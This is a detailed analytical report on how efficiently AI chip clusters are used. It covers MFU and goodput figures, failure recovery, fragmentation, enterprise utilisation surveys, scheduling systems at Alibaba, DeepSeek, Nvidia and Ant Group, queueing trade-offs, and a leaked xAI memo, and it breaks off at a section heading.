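But MFU is a poor way to compare different generations of chip. Beam's GB300 chips have a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so at 21% each one did about 470 trillion useful operations a second. DeepSeek's H800 chips peak at 989 trillion, so each did about 385 to 430 trillion. Reflection got more work out of each chip than DeepSeek at roughly half the MFU. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a similar speed in tests of its training system, about 450 trillion operations per GPU per second. An analyst who assumed that Beam's chips ran at 40% of peak would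 have overestimated the computation in its main training run by a factor of almost two.

MFU can also vary between stages of the same project. When Reflection later trained Beam on longer texts, MFU fell to 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000. Some of this fall may be because the MFU calculation leaves out attention, which made up only about 2% of the arithmetic in the main run but more for longer texts. The 7.7% figure may therefore noticeably understate the useful work the chips did.

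Accounting errors are less likely to explain the low MFU figures for large runs in general. Pedersen and colleagues compared reported MFU with their estimate from hardware counters over 711 hours of training on 6,144 GPUs, and the two agreed to within one percentage point on average.

Some companies publish only relative figures. ByteDance's paper charts the MFU of two large jobs as a multiple of each job's lowest value. The chart shows that MFU improved, but not whether it rose from 20% to 25% or from 40% to 50%.

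### Failures and restarts

The more chips a training job uses, the more often a failure stops it. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them. Faults in the GPUs themselves caused 30.1% of all interruptions, and faults in their memory caused 17.2%.

At the same failure rate per chip, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* assumes a more pessimistic 18 minutes. If each recovery takes 10 minutes, the job makes progress for 8 minutes out of every 18, or 44% of the time. The paper calculates that its method, which lets unaffected groups of chips carry on, would raise this to 80%. Neither percentage was measured in a long run at that scale.

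In Beam's records of restarts, it took a median of 5.5 minutes to detect the failure, shut down the job and find new machines for it, and another 4.2 minutes to start the training software. Even then the chips were slow, and the median time to regain 95% of normal speed was 50 minutes. On 19 occasions the job crashed again before it regained full speed.

Restarts account for only part of Beam's lost time. A goodput of 77% over 21.9 days means about five days produced no lasting progress. Other uses of the cluster took 1.7 of those days. At the median of 9.7 minutes each, 103 recoveries would account for another 0.7 days. The remaining two and a half days or so were presumably spent repeating work done since the last checkpoint and on recoveries that took much longer than the median.

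Some faults slow a job without stopping it. Over three months, ByteDance's system recorded 38,236 failures that produced an explicit error and 5,948 that did not, such as jobs that hung or slowed down. Together, that is about one failure every three minutes, so the counts presumably cover many jobs besides the one on 9,600 GPUs. Overheating can slow chips, and ByteDance checks for it by comparing temperatures with drops in MFU.

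Finding a slow chip among thousands is difficult because the others have to wait for it and slow down too. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that continuously records what each GPU in a training job is doing and narrows the search from tens of thousands of candidates to fewer than ten. The system has run for over six months on a production cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses 55 days of monitoring data from a smaller cluster of 504 GPUs and finds that a few machines accounted for a disproportionate share of the times operators had to take a server out of use.

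Operators also hold back spare chips. Beam's main job used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, and the other eight did less urgent work until the job needed them. At 64 per rack, the job's 6,144 GPUs would have spanned 96 racks, which contain 6,912 GPUs. The published MFU and goodput cover only the 6,144, so they leave out a ninth of the installed chips.

### Fragmentation, data and communication

Fragmentation occurs when enough chips are free in total but no job in the queue can use them. According to *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026), a study of records from Alibaba's clusters found plenty of idle GPUs, but they were scattered across machines, lacked available CPUs, were too far apart on the network, or were reserved. It also found that leftover fractions of GPUs had become a fairly minor problem and that whole idle GPUs were now the main one.

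*COMPASS-ABS* (2026) follows the process over 90 minutes in a simulation that replays job records. The next job in the queue needed more than 30 completely empty servers. Under five common scheduling methods, only 20 to 30 were empty, while 60 to 80 others were partly occupied. The queue stayed blocked throughout, even though more GPUs were idle than the job needed, and utilisation remained between 80% and 90%. An outsider who saw 15% of chips idle in such a case could wrongly conclude that the owner had spare capacity.

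Chips assigned to a job may still have to wait for data. Lei and colleagues examined the ten seconds before each execution-idle period. Heavy traffic between the GPU and the rest of its server preceded 48% of these periods, and heavy network traffic preceded 17%. Another 33% followed a burst of computation, as happens when a serving system runs out of requests. The researchers could not inspect users' programs, so these are only correlations, but they suggest that loading and moving data is a common cause of delay. More than half of the GPUs were L40-type chips, which lack Nvidia's fast direct links, so the proportions may differ in a frontier developer's cluster.

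Communication takes more time as a job spreads over more chips, because the chips have to combine their results after each step before they can continue. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts this overhead at 10–15% for 64 GPUs. If the model is too large for one group of chips, operators may divide its layers among several groups, and the later groups wait for the earlier ones at the start of each batch. The same book estimates the overhead from this waiting at 15–25% with four groups. According to the book, network congestion can also make a 512-GPU job two to three times slower if operators place it on randomly chosen servers.

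Princeton's network was slow enough that the effect was visible directly in the logs. One 16-GPU job used the full network bandwidth for two seconds at a time, and its GPUs were completely idle for one second in every seven. This pattern repeated for 12 hours.

Software can cause similar delays on much faster networks. During Beam's training, a small program that rescales numbers between layers occupied so many of each chip's processing units that the communication programs could not run at the same time. Reflection replaced the program, which cut the time per training step by 10%.

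### VentureBeat's survey and Cast AI's telemetry

Reports about ordinary businesses describe much lower utilisation. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of respondents whose organisations had AI in production reported that "the GPUs they use sit idle at least half the time". VentureBeat, a technology news company, surveyed people at organisations with 100 or more employees and consultants who serve such organisations. The September survey had 102 qualified respondents in total, and even a random sample of all 102 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

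机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, puts the share of enterprises with GPU utilisation below 50% at 79% for July, August and September combined, based on surveys with 385 qualified respondents. The share was stable from month to month, ranging from 77% to 81%.

Repeating the survey reduces random error but does not fix the vague wording of the question. "Idle" might mean that a GPU has no job, that it has a job but is waiting, or that it is running well below capacity. The Chinese article's headline describes the finding as utilisation below half, which is a different claim. A chip that works all day at 30% of its capacity has a utilisation below half but is never idle in the first two senses. Respondents also report impressions, which may not be based on measurement. A company with ten GPUs counts as much as one with ten thousand, so the survey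 cannot show what share of all enterprise GPUs is idle.

The Chinese article acknowledges that some of the idleness may be deliberate, because companies keep GPUs in reserve for busy periods. It also suggests that many companies bought GPUs during the shortage for fear of missing out, then found that their staff preferred models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which run on chips owned by other companies.

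Cast AI's *Kubernetes Optimization Report* (2026) puts average GPU utilisation at 5%. Kubernetes is software that schedules programs on a cluster, and Cast AI sells a product that automates Kubernetes to cut costs. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the company measured clusters that its customers rent from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters* (Knowles, 2026) gives the sample as 23,000 clusters. This sample is much larger than VentureBeat's, and its data come from monitoring software instead of people's impressions.

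The sample is unlikely to be representative, though. Cast AI took all its measurements before the customers switched on its automation. Companies that approach a firm selling cost savings probably waste more than average, and Cast AI has a commercial interest in reporting a low figure. Presumably only some of the 23,000 clusters contain GPUs. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* refers to "millions of GPUs" in its headline, but the millions in Cast AI's report are compute resources of all kinds, including ordinary processors, memory and storage.

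Cast AI also uses "GPU utilization" in more than one sense. In one of its examples, utilisation rises from about 100% to 200–300% when several programs share GPUs. A chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time, so this figure must compare the GPUs that programs request with the GPUs that exist. By that measure, a cluster in which every program has its own GPU scores 100%, even if the chips are nearly always idle.

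According to Cast AI, 5% utilisation means that organisations have roughly 20 times as much GPU capacity as they use at any given moment, but they could not give up 95% of it. Cast AI found that utilisation varies widely over the day, which suggests that customers rent enough for their busiest hours. In its showcase example, a customer that put seven models on shared GPUs and made other changes cut its costs by just over 70%, a factor of three or four. According to the report, customers also hold on to idle GPUs because new ones take a long time to get and prices have been rising.

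Higher utilisation is possible under the same conditions. One cluster of 136 H200 GPUs in Cast AI's data sustained 49%.

### Whether the enterprise figures apply to hyperscalers and frontier developers

VentureBeat's survey provides almost no information about the fleets that hyperscalers own. Because it gives every respondent equal weight, it could not measure the fleets of five very large owners even if all five took part.

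Cast AI's data concern hyperscalers' chips, since its customers rent from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If a customer rents a GPU from Amazon all day but uses it only 5% of the time, Amazon would record it as fully rented, while the GPU's own counters would show it as nearly idle. Some of the capacity that hyperscalers rent out is therefore probably barely used. Cast AI's data don't show how much, and they exclude the chips that hyperscalers use themselves or rent in bulk to frontier developers.

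The 5% figure is clearly wrong for large-scale training. Beam's MFU of 21% rules it out for that run, because a chip active only 5% of the time cannot do 21% of its maximum arithmetic. The 25% average at Nvidia is further evidence against it. Google's scheduling figure of over 95% concerns a different loss, but it shows that one hyperscaler's internal jobs rarely lack the chips they need.

Inference is harder to judge. Lei and colleagues replayed public records of requests to services from OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Azure on a small, fixed group of L40S GPUs running one 13-billion-parameter model. The GPUs were execution-idle 14% to 76% of the time, depending on the service and the type of request, with even very short pauses counted. Large providers can pool requests from millions of users and move chips between models, which should reduce such gaps. The researchers present the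 replay as evidence that the problem can occur outside universities, not as an estimate of its size.

Enterprise GPUs can also sit idle while frontier developers' GPUs are busy. Among the companies in VentureBeat's surveys that had idle GPUs and planned to buy new computing platforms, 90% were looking at public clouds and model providers, and only 8% at expanding their own clusters. If companies leave their own GPUs idle because they send their work to OpenAI or Anthropic, their low utilisation would coincide with higher demand at those developers. Better evidence about frontier developers has to come from the developers themselves, including a leaked xAI memo discussed two sections later.

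### Reported figures by source

| Source | Measure | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | Allocation rate | One university cluster, year to date | 77.7% |
| Sheinberg and colleagues | SM activity, whole cluster | 319 GPUs at Princeton, autumn 2024 | 29% |
| Lei and colleagues | Execution-idle share of time with a program loaded | 756 university GPUs, jobs of two hours or more, early 2026 | 19–20% |
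| *SAKURAONE* | GPU utilisation, median | Jobs on 17–32 servers in a language-model cluster | 98.4% |
| *The Ghost in the Datacenter* | Effective training time | Meta's Llama 3 run, 16,384 GPUs, 2024 | Over 90% |
| *The Ghost in the Datacenter* | Effective training time | ByteDance, 9,600 GPUs over three months | 97% |
| *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* | Share of elapsed time training on new data | One company's largest advertising models | 50–60% |
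| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Goodput | Main training run, 6,144 GPUs | 77.0% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | MFU, steady | Main training run, 6,144 GPUs | 21% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | MFU, average | 608 training jobs at Nvidia | 25.1% |
| VentureBeat | Respondents who say their GPUs idle at least half the time | Enterprises with AI in production, from 102 respondents, September 2026 | 81% |
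| Cast AI | "GPU utilization", average | Rented Kubernetes clusters before automation, 2025 to April 2026 | 5% |

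## Tests of scheduling methods that keep clusters busy

Schedulers can shorten the time chips spend without a job and take chips back from jobs that have stopped using them, but they can't repair chips or speed up slow code. A company that runs its own work on its own cluster is well placed to do this, because it can decide which jobs are urgent and usually has more experiments waiting than chips to run them on.

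### Filling a cluster with the owner's own work

Operators first sort jobs into priority classes. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that Alibaba runs on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. High-priority jobs, such as training language models and serving users, keep their GPUs until they finish. Low-priority jobs, such as batch work and experimental training, run on the remaining GPUs and may lose them at any time.

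A quota limits how many chips low-priority jobs can hold. GFS forecasts how many chips each department will need for urgent work and recalculates the quota every five minutes. In a simulation, low-priority jobs waited about 10 minutes on average with these forecasts, and almost three hours when the quota was instead based on each department's peak demand from the week before.

If an urgent job arrives and no suitable chips are free, the scheduler preempts low-priority jobs, which means that it stops them and takes their chips. A preempted job later resumes from its last checkpoint, so it loses whatever it did after that:

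work lost = number of GPUs × time since the last checkpoint

Stopping a 64-GPU job half an hour after its last checkpoint wastes 32 GPU-hours, while stopping an 8-GPU job two hours after its last checkpoint wastes 16. GFS scores servers on both this waste and the number of jobs it would have to evict, and picks the servers with the lowest combined score.

DeepSeek's scheduler can preempt any running task on its cluster, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). During reinforcement learning, this may interrupt the model in the middle of a long answer. DeepSeek's software therefore records each token as the model produces it and saves the model's working memory when it has to stop, so that the answer can resume from the same point. Restarting interrupted answers from the beginning would waste computing time. It would also teach the model to write short answers, because these are more likely to finish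 before an interruption and would be overrepresented in training.

Backfilling puts small jobs into gaps that a large job can't use yet. Suppose a job needs 64 GPUs, 40 are free now, and the other 24 will be free in three hours. Without backfilling, the 40 GPUs sit idle for three hours, which wastes 120 GPU-hours. Filling them with two-hour jobs recovers 80 of those GPU-hours without delaying the large job, if the small jobs end on time.

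Mamirov (2025), in *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling*, simulated 1,000 jobs on 64 GPUs. Simple rules, such as first come, first served or shortest job first, kept 45–67% of the GPUs in use and left as many as 156 jobs waiting longer than half an hour. Backfilling based on predictions kept 76% of the GPUs in use. The cluster was small and the jobs were artificial, so the ranking of the methods is probably more useful to an operator than the percentages.

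Packing reduces fragmentation by keeping whole servers free. When placing a new job, GFS gives priority to the fullest server that can take it. It also groups urgent jobs together and low-priority jobs together, so that it can later clear a whole server by preemption. In Alibaba's records from October 2024, 70% of requests were for all eight GPUs of a server. Jobs of that size waited a median of 4.8 hours, even though allocation rates for the cluster's A100, A800 and H800 chips were only 63–74%.

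Moving work between regions lets an operator use idle chips elsewhere, and *LiveR* (2026) cites a "planet-scale" scheduler called Singularity from as early as 2022. User requests are small enough to redirect easily, but models are not. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that copying a model from a training cluster to a serving cluster could take up to 145 seconds even over a very fast link. In reinforcement learning, the operator must repeat the copy after every update. But more than 95% of the model's parameters typically stay the same between updates, so Gao and colleagues send only the changes. This cuts the transfer to 20 seconds or less over an ordinary 20-gigabit connection.

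### The daily cycle and DeepSeek's inference system

In most serving fleets, the largest predictable gap in use comes at night. Gao and colleagues analysed a day of Microsoft request records and found that the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average traffic. Demand inside companies also follows office hours. At Alibaba, urgent jobs evicted as many as 94% of low-priority tasks between 10 a.m. and noon, compared with about 2% in quiet hours.

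DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a 2025 account of its inference system, gives unusually complete figures. DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models on nodes of eight H800 GPUs each. It used all of these nodes for inference by day and moved some to research and training at night. Over the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, inference occupied 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average. It used 5,442 node-hours in total, compared with the 6,672 it would have used if DeepSeek had kept the peak number running all day.

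node-hours freed = (278 − 226.75) × 24 = 1,230

The freed time came to 9,840 GPU-hours a day, or 18% of the capacity that inference needed at its peak. This equals 410 GPUs running around the clock. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, it was worth about $19,700 a day.

DeepSeek did not say how it divided these hours between research and training, or how much of the time went into switching. The data cover only one day, and the figure counts nodes without measuring how busy they were. DeepSeek's peak node count was only 1.23 times its average, a much smaller variation than in the Microsoft traffic. Its demand may have been steadier, or its nodes may have had more spare capacity at night.

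DeepSeek's account allows a rough estimate of how hard its serving chips worked over the day. Users sent 608 billion tokens, of which 342 billion were already cached, and the models wrote 168 billion, so the chips had to process about 434 billion. V3 and R1 use about 37 billion parameters per token, so at 2 FLOP per parameter this required 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. An average of 1,814 GPUs could have performed 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in that time at their 8-bit peak, which gives an MFU of about 10%. The true figure is somewhat higher because this calculation leaves out attention. DeepSeek's scheduling was thorough, but an MFU this low is not unusual for inference.

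Operators can also keep clusters busy at night by shifting customers' work to those hours. In early 2025, according to Chen's *AI by night*, DeepSeek offered discounts of up to 75% between 12.30 and 8.30 a.m. because daytime demand was straining its servers. In August 2026 it introduced a new scheme with off-peak prices at half the peak rate (DeepSeek, 2026). Peak hours run from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, according to TechNode. The gap between the two periods suggests that demand drops noticeably when office workers have lunch.

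A large training run can also use gaps in a cluster's schedule. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes training an open language model on Alps, a shared public supercomputer, using 512 nodes for the larger version. For part of the project, the developers trained in whatever night and weekend windows were available and changed the schedule at short notice.

### Before and after at Alibaba

Alibaba has published results for two scheduling systems. GFS is designed to assign jobs to more of a cluster's chips, and Aegaeon is designed to serve the same users with fewer chips.

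Duan and colleagues compared January 2024, before Alibaba introduced GFS, with October 2024, after it. Allocation rates rose by 7% to 23%, depending on the chip, and reached 98.7% for the A10, a smaller GPU. The share of low-priority runs that ended in eviction fell below 10% for every chip type. The researchers value the gain at about $460,000 a month, or roughly $44 per GPU.

The published baselines are inconsistent, however. A 7% rise to 98.7% implies that the A10's allocation rate started at about 92%, but a table elsewhere in the paper lists it as 84.6%. That table describes October 2024, when GFS was supposedly already running. The paper also gives an average eviction rate of 49.5% for that month, which is incompatible with a rate below 10% on the same cluster at the same time. Demand may also have changed over the nine months. GFS probably helped, since it beat four other schedulers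 in simulations based on real job records, but the size of the improvement in production is uncertain.

*Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of unpopular models taking up GPUs at companies that offer many models. It reports that 94% of the 779 models on an Alibaba marketplace received only 1.35% of requests but occupied 17.7% of some 30,000 GPUs, because each needed its own GPUs in case a request came.

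Several models can share a GPU, but its memory usually holds only two or three of them. Another option is to keep the models in the server's ordinary memory and load each one when a request arrives. This saves less than one might expect, because answers take a long time to generate. If requests arrive at random, the expected number of models with at least one request in progress is

active models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

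where M is the number of models, λ is the number of requests per second for each, and T is the time needed to answer one. In Alibaba's data, a typical model got a request every 27 seconds and took 17 seconds to answer it. With 100 such models, about 46 are active at any moment. If a GPU has to finish one model's answer before it loads another model, the operator needs about 46 GPUs to avoid long waits.

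Aegaeon gets below this number by switching models in the middle of an answer. A GPU generates some tokens for one user, saves its working memory, loads another model in less than a second, and generates some tokens for another user. The first user doesn't notice the pause if the system has already generated slightly more text than it has displayed. In tests, ten GPUs generated answers for 70 models, which Xiang and colleagues describe as seven models per GPU. Six more GPUs processed the users' prompts, so the average over all 16 was closer to four.

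In a trial deployment, Alibaba moved 47 models from 1,192 H20 GPUs to 213, or 82% fewer. Before the change, average GPU utilisation ranged from 13.3% for the least busy model instance to 33.9% for the busiest. Afterwards, it averaged 48.1% over 70 hours.

The old set-up used far more GPUs than it needed to run one copy of every model, so some of the saving may have come from running fewer spare copies rather than from faster switching. With the new system's settings, running one copy of every model takes 104 GPUs in total (one for each of 28 small models and four for each of 19 large ones). Alibaba had been using more than eleven times that number, presumably to cover bursts in demand, failures and several regions. The utilisation figures also don't match the saving very well. Moving the same work onto 213 GPUs should raise utilisation 5.6-fold, so a final level of 48.1% implies a starting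 average of 8.6%, well below even the least busy instance. Different measuring periods might explain this.

Aegaeon's advantage also depends on users tolerating delays. The main tests allowed ten seconds for the first token and a tenth of a second for each later token. When Xiang and colleagues cut both limits to a fifth of those values, Aegaeon no longer outperformed a system that keeps two models in each GPU's memory.

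### Nvidia's search for idle jobs

Nvidia's *Making GPU Clusters More Efficient with NVIDIA Data Center Monitoring Tools* covers GPUs that are assigned to jobs but sit idle. On its research clusters, Nvidia found that some jobs processed data on CPUs while holding GPUs they didn't need. Others reserved a whole server but used only part of it, got stuck, or were interactive sessions that someone forgot to close.

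Nvidia matched GPU utilisation readings with the scheduler's records and counted a job as idle after a full hour of continuous inactivity. It then built several tools:

- A "reaper" ends idle jobs and returns their GPUs to the scheduler. Researchers can adjust its threshold if their jobs have long pauses for good reasons.
- A "linter" looks for badly configured jobs, such as those that reserve eight GPUs and use two.
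- Another tool cancels defunct jobs. Because the clusters limit how long a job can run, researchers often queue long chains of follow-up jobs and leave them there when they no longer need them.

Nvidia also showed researchers how much idle time their own jobs caused. Waste fell from about 5.5% to about 1%. On a 10,000-GPU cluster, that would free about 450 GPUs.

The hour-long threshold makes both percentages look small. With a threshold of five seconds, Lei and colleagues found loaded GPUs idle for almost a fifth of the time. A job that pauses for 50 minutes in every hour would not count as waste in Nvidia's programme. The programme also relies on the standard GPU utilisation reading, so the reaper could miss a job that freezes as Samsung's did.

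Nvidia ranks fully idle jobs as a moderately frequent problem, less common than jobs that use their chips inefficiently but more common than broken or unallocated chips. This fits Google's finding that scheduling causes only a small part of its fleet's losses. On a well-run cluster, most of the remaining waste occurs inside jobs, where a scheduler can do little to reduce it.

### Lending chips for minutes or seconds

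Most scheduling systems treat a model that serves users as permanently busy, but it may go for minutes without a request. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, studied rarely used models at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They replayed a week of requests to models on 1,100 H20 GPUs. Suspending each model after 60 seconds without a request would have freed 38% of the GPU time for batch jobs or reinforcement learning, the equivalent of 417 GPUs.

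These scheduling methods depend almost entirely on how quickly an idle model can resume work. Ant Group's system moves idle models to the server's ordinary memory. In one test, a large model was ready again in about four seconds, compared with more than four minutes when started from scratch. With the longer delay, the company could lend less than 8% of GPU time without breaking its service commitments to users.

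The borrower is also interrupted often. A typical GPU would have been called back about 99 times a day, and half of the loans would have lasted about a minute or less. Even so, loans of over an hour made up most of the borrowed time. In a four-hour test on one server, a borrower that paused and resumed its work produced 22% more tokens than one that had to restart interrupted requests.

The 38% is an upper bound because Shi and colleagues chose quiet services and assumed that any free GPU would always have a borrower. In the server test, the slowest 1% of users' requests waited at least 10 seconds for a first token. Batch customers might not mind that wait, but chatbot users probably would.

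Gao and colleagues avoid the delay by keeping both models on the chip all the time. When they replayed a day of real requests on eight H800s, the GPUs averaged only 18.9% SM activity. Their system, ROSE, uses the spare capacity for reinforcement learning and holds that work back whenever users' requests surge. In tests with up to 64 serving GPUs, training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems with a fixed set of GPUs, and ROSE still met the latency targets for users. But those systems couldn't use the serving GPUs, so much of the gain comes from extra hardware. ROSE generated the training answers 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as systems that also borrowed GPUs but had to start them up each time.

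Similar gaps appear inside a single reinforcement-learning job. In the runs Gao and colleagues measured, three quarters of the model's attempts finished within the first 30% of the time set aside for them, and many GPUs then waited for the rest to finish. *TIDE* (2026) proposes moving the unfinished attempts onto fewer GPUs so that the other GPUs can start training on the finished ones.

### Waiting times near full load

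All of these methods try to raise utilisation, but a cluster with no spare capacity makes people wait. Queueing theory gives a simple estimate of how long. Imagine a block of GPUs that runs one job at a time. Jobs arrive at random, and their lengths vary widely around an average. If the block is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, a new job finds on average ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) jobs ahead of it, including the one that is running. Its average wait is therefore

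waiting time = average job length × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

The wait is as long as one job at 50% load, nine jobs at 90% and 99 jobs at 99%. Sharing several blocks among all users shortens the wait a lot, because a new job can take whichever block becomes free first. The table uses jobs that last four hours on average. The last column comes from the Erlang C formula, which extends the same calculation to several blocks.

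| Average load | Average wait, one block | Average wait, ten shared blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 16 hours | 49 minutes |
| 90% | 36 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 95% | 76 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 99% | 396 hours | 39 hours |

In both columns, raising the load from 90% to 99% adds a tenth to the work done and makes the wait more than ten times as long. A large cluster can run at a higher load than a small one for the same wait. But a job that needs most of a cluster can't benefit from sharing, so its wait is closer to that of the single block.

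The wait can easily hurt a research team more than idle chips would have. A researcher who needs the result of each four-hour experiment to design the next can run six a day on an empty cluster, if each starts as soon as the last finishes. A 6.6-hour wait before each one reduces that to just over two a day.

Preemption makes the trade-off between utilisation and waiting time much less severe. An urgent job that can interrupt less urgent ones waits only for other urgent jobs, so its wait depends on the urgent load rather than the total load. In Duan and colleagues' simulations of GFS, quadrupling the number of low-priority jobs raised their average wait from 5 minutes to 48, while urgent jobs waited about half a minute in both cases. An operator can therefore run a cluster close to full if enough of the work can wait.

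Services for users still need some slack, because a burst can arrive faster than the operator can free chips. In a small test on two A100s, *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026) found that an average load of 90% was acceptable, with limits of 2.5 seconds for the first token and 0.05 seconds for each later one. The test used 15-minute windows, so the 10% reserve covers short bursts but not the daily cycle. A fleet that runs at 90% in its busiest minute, when traffic is 1.7 times the average, has an average load of only 0.9 ÷ 1.7 = 53%, and other work has to fill the rest.

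Some providers evidently run with too little spare capacity. When DeepSeek compared V4 with its competitors, it left some results for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 blank because those services were too busy to respond. It dropped GPT-5.4 from one comparison because many of its requests to that model failed.

### Filler work and the allocation rate

A scheduler that always has low-priority work available can keep the allocation rate near 100%, however little that work is worth. An hour of a final training run counts the same in this rate as an hour of an experiment that nobody urgently needs. Duan and colleagues state that they designed GFS to raise the allocation rate, not utilisation.

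Cloud companies typically sell preemptible GPU time at 60–90% below the normal price, which gives some idea of how much less filler work is worth than urgent work. Suppose urgent jobs hold 70% of a cluster and filler holds 28%, for an allocation rate of 98%. If an hour of filler is worth a quarter of an urgent hour, the cluster produces as much value as one running only urgent jobs at 77% allocation (70% + 28% ÷ 4). It is hard to know how much less a company's own experiments are worth, and a few of them may turn out to be worth more than anything else on the cluster.

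In Ant Group's records, about 3,000 GPUs besides the 1,100 in the replay ran models that received no real requests. The company keeps these models deployed so that it can return to an older version or run tests later. A scheduler would list all these GPUs as allocated, and their utilisation readings were above zero because automatic health checks kept sending the models small tasks to make sure they still worked.

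## What filings, contracts and leaked memos show

Companies that own large fleets of AI chips rarely publish their cluster logs, so outsiders rely on remarks to investors, securities filings and leaks to learn how these companies divide their chips and how well they use them. SpaceX is unusually well documented because a memo leaked from xAI, the AI developer SpaceX absorbed, and because both SpaceX and its largest tenant, Anthropic, filed to go public in 2026.

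### What hyperscalers tell investors

Hyperscalers say only in outline how they divide their chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. This figure divides the compute by customer rather than by type of work. A business's question to a Gemini model counts towards the cloud half, while the same question asked in Google's own app presumably counts towards the other half. The figure therefore gives little idea of how much of the compute goes to research and how much to serving users.

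Microsoft has said which uses get new computing capacity first, but not how much each receives. On an earnings call in January 2026, its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that new capacity went first to the company's own products, such as its Copilot assistants, and then to research and product development. Azure, the cloud business, got the remainder. Azure had grown by 39%, and Hood said it would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs that Microsoft had brought online in the previous two quarters. Because she gave no exact figure, analysts can't calculate how many GPUs went elsewhere. Azure's sales are a poor guide to the size of Microsoft's fleet, because Microsoft decides how much capacity Azure has to sell.

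When it reported its 2024 results, Meta said that most of its capital spending in 2025 would go to its core business, which includes the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and that a smaller part would go to generative AI. Capital spending also covers land, buildings and ordinary servers, so the core business may not get most of the AI chips.

These statements leave out how hard the chips work. The best-known figure for that at a frontier developer comes from a leak.

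### The leaked xAI memo

An internal xAI memo put the company's MFU at about 11%. MFU is the arithmetic a company's models require as a share of what its chips could do at peak speed. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* attributes the figure to a person who saw the memo, and says that xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. Business Insider had reported on the memo earlier. The two reports make it fairly likely that the memo exists, but both rely on the same document, so they don't independently confirm the 11% figure.

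An MFU of 11% doesn't measure how many GPUs were idle. Every GPU could have been busy all day at 11% of its peak speed, or half could have been switched off while the other half ran at 22%. Some readers took the figure to mean that 89% of the chips stood idle. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* calculates that the company was using the equivalent of 60,000 GPUs out of more than half a million.

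The comparison with 60,000 GPUs is also misleading because those GPUs would have to run at 100% of their peak to match xAI's output, which no real training job achieves. At an MFU of 40%, a company would need about 137,500 GPUs to do the same work as 500,000 at 11%. That is still a large loss, but the ratio is about 3.6 to 1, rather than the 8.3 to 1 implied by Wccftech's number.

xAI's output was also large in absolute terms. If all the chips had been H100s, the fleet would have performed

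500,000 × 0.11 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

At that rate, it could have matched the low estimate for GPT-4o's training, 10^25 FLOP, in about two days.

Whether 11% is bad depends on what xAI was averaging, which neither article explains. It would be poor for a large training run, at about half of what Reflection AI reported for Beam. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that 11% was "appallingly low" and that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to get above 40%.

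An average of 11% would be much less surprising for a whole fleet. Only about 14% of the peak capacity of Beam's chips went into the finished model once interruptions and slow restarts are counted, and DeepSeek's serving chips ran at roughly 10% of peak. A company that trained like Reflection and served users like DeepSeek could easily average 11%, especially if some of its chips were idle.

The Information's own explanation suggests that its figure is a fleet-wide average. It describes training as "bursty" because researchers run many experiments at once and then stop to study the results. These pauses lower a fleet's average utilisation, but not the MFU of a run in progress. If this explanation is right, the rival's 40% is probably the wrong comparison.

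Wccftech makes a similar comparison in its headline, giving 43–46% for the "fleets" of Meta and Google. These percentages look like the ones Google published for PaLM in 2022 and Meta published for Llama 3 in 2024, each of which describes a single training run that went well.

The MFU figure also depends on the number format used for the chips' peak speed. If xAI divided by the 8-bit peak, the same work would give an MFU of about 22% by the more usual 16-bit standard. The memo is decent evidence that xAI was getting less from its chips than it wanted, but weak evidence of how far it was behind its rivals.

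### Mixed chips at Colossus 1

Mixed hardware may have caused part of the problem. If a training job at Colossus 1 gives every chip an equal share of the work, the site's 30,000 Blackwells finish early and sit idle until its 200,000 older GPUs are done. The site then performs like 230,000 H100s instead of the 276,000 that its peak rate implies.

This loss of about a sixth would reduce an MFU of 40% to 33%, so mixed chips alone cannot explain a figure as low as 11%. Operators can also avoid much of the loss by giving faster chips more work or running separate jobs on each type of chip.

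Slow links between chips could do more damage. In the short news brief *SpaceX now rents AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, Scott mentions latency problems at Colossus 1 as well as chip bottlenecks. This fits the earlier Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect the site to its other data centres. Such problems matter most for a single job spread over the whole site and much less for inference, where a few chips can answer a request without waiting for the rest. A tenant with many users may therefore be able to make good use of a site that suits its owner badly.

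### SpaceX's first contract with Anthropic

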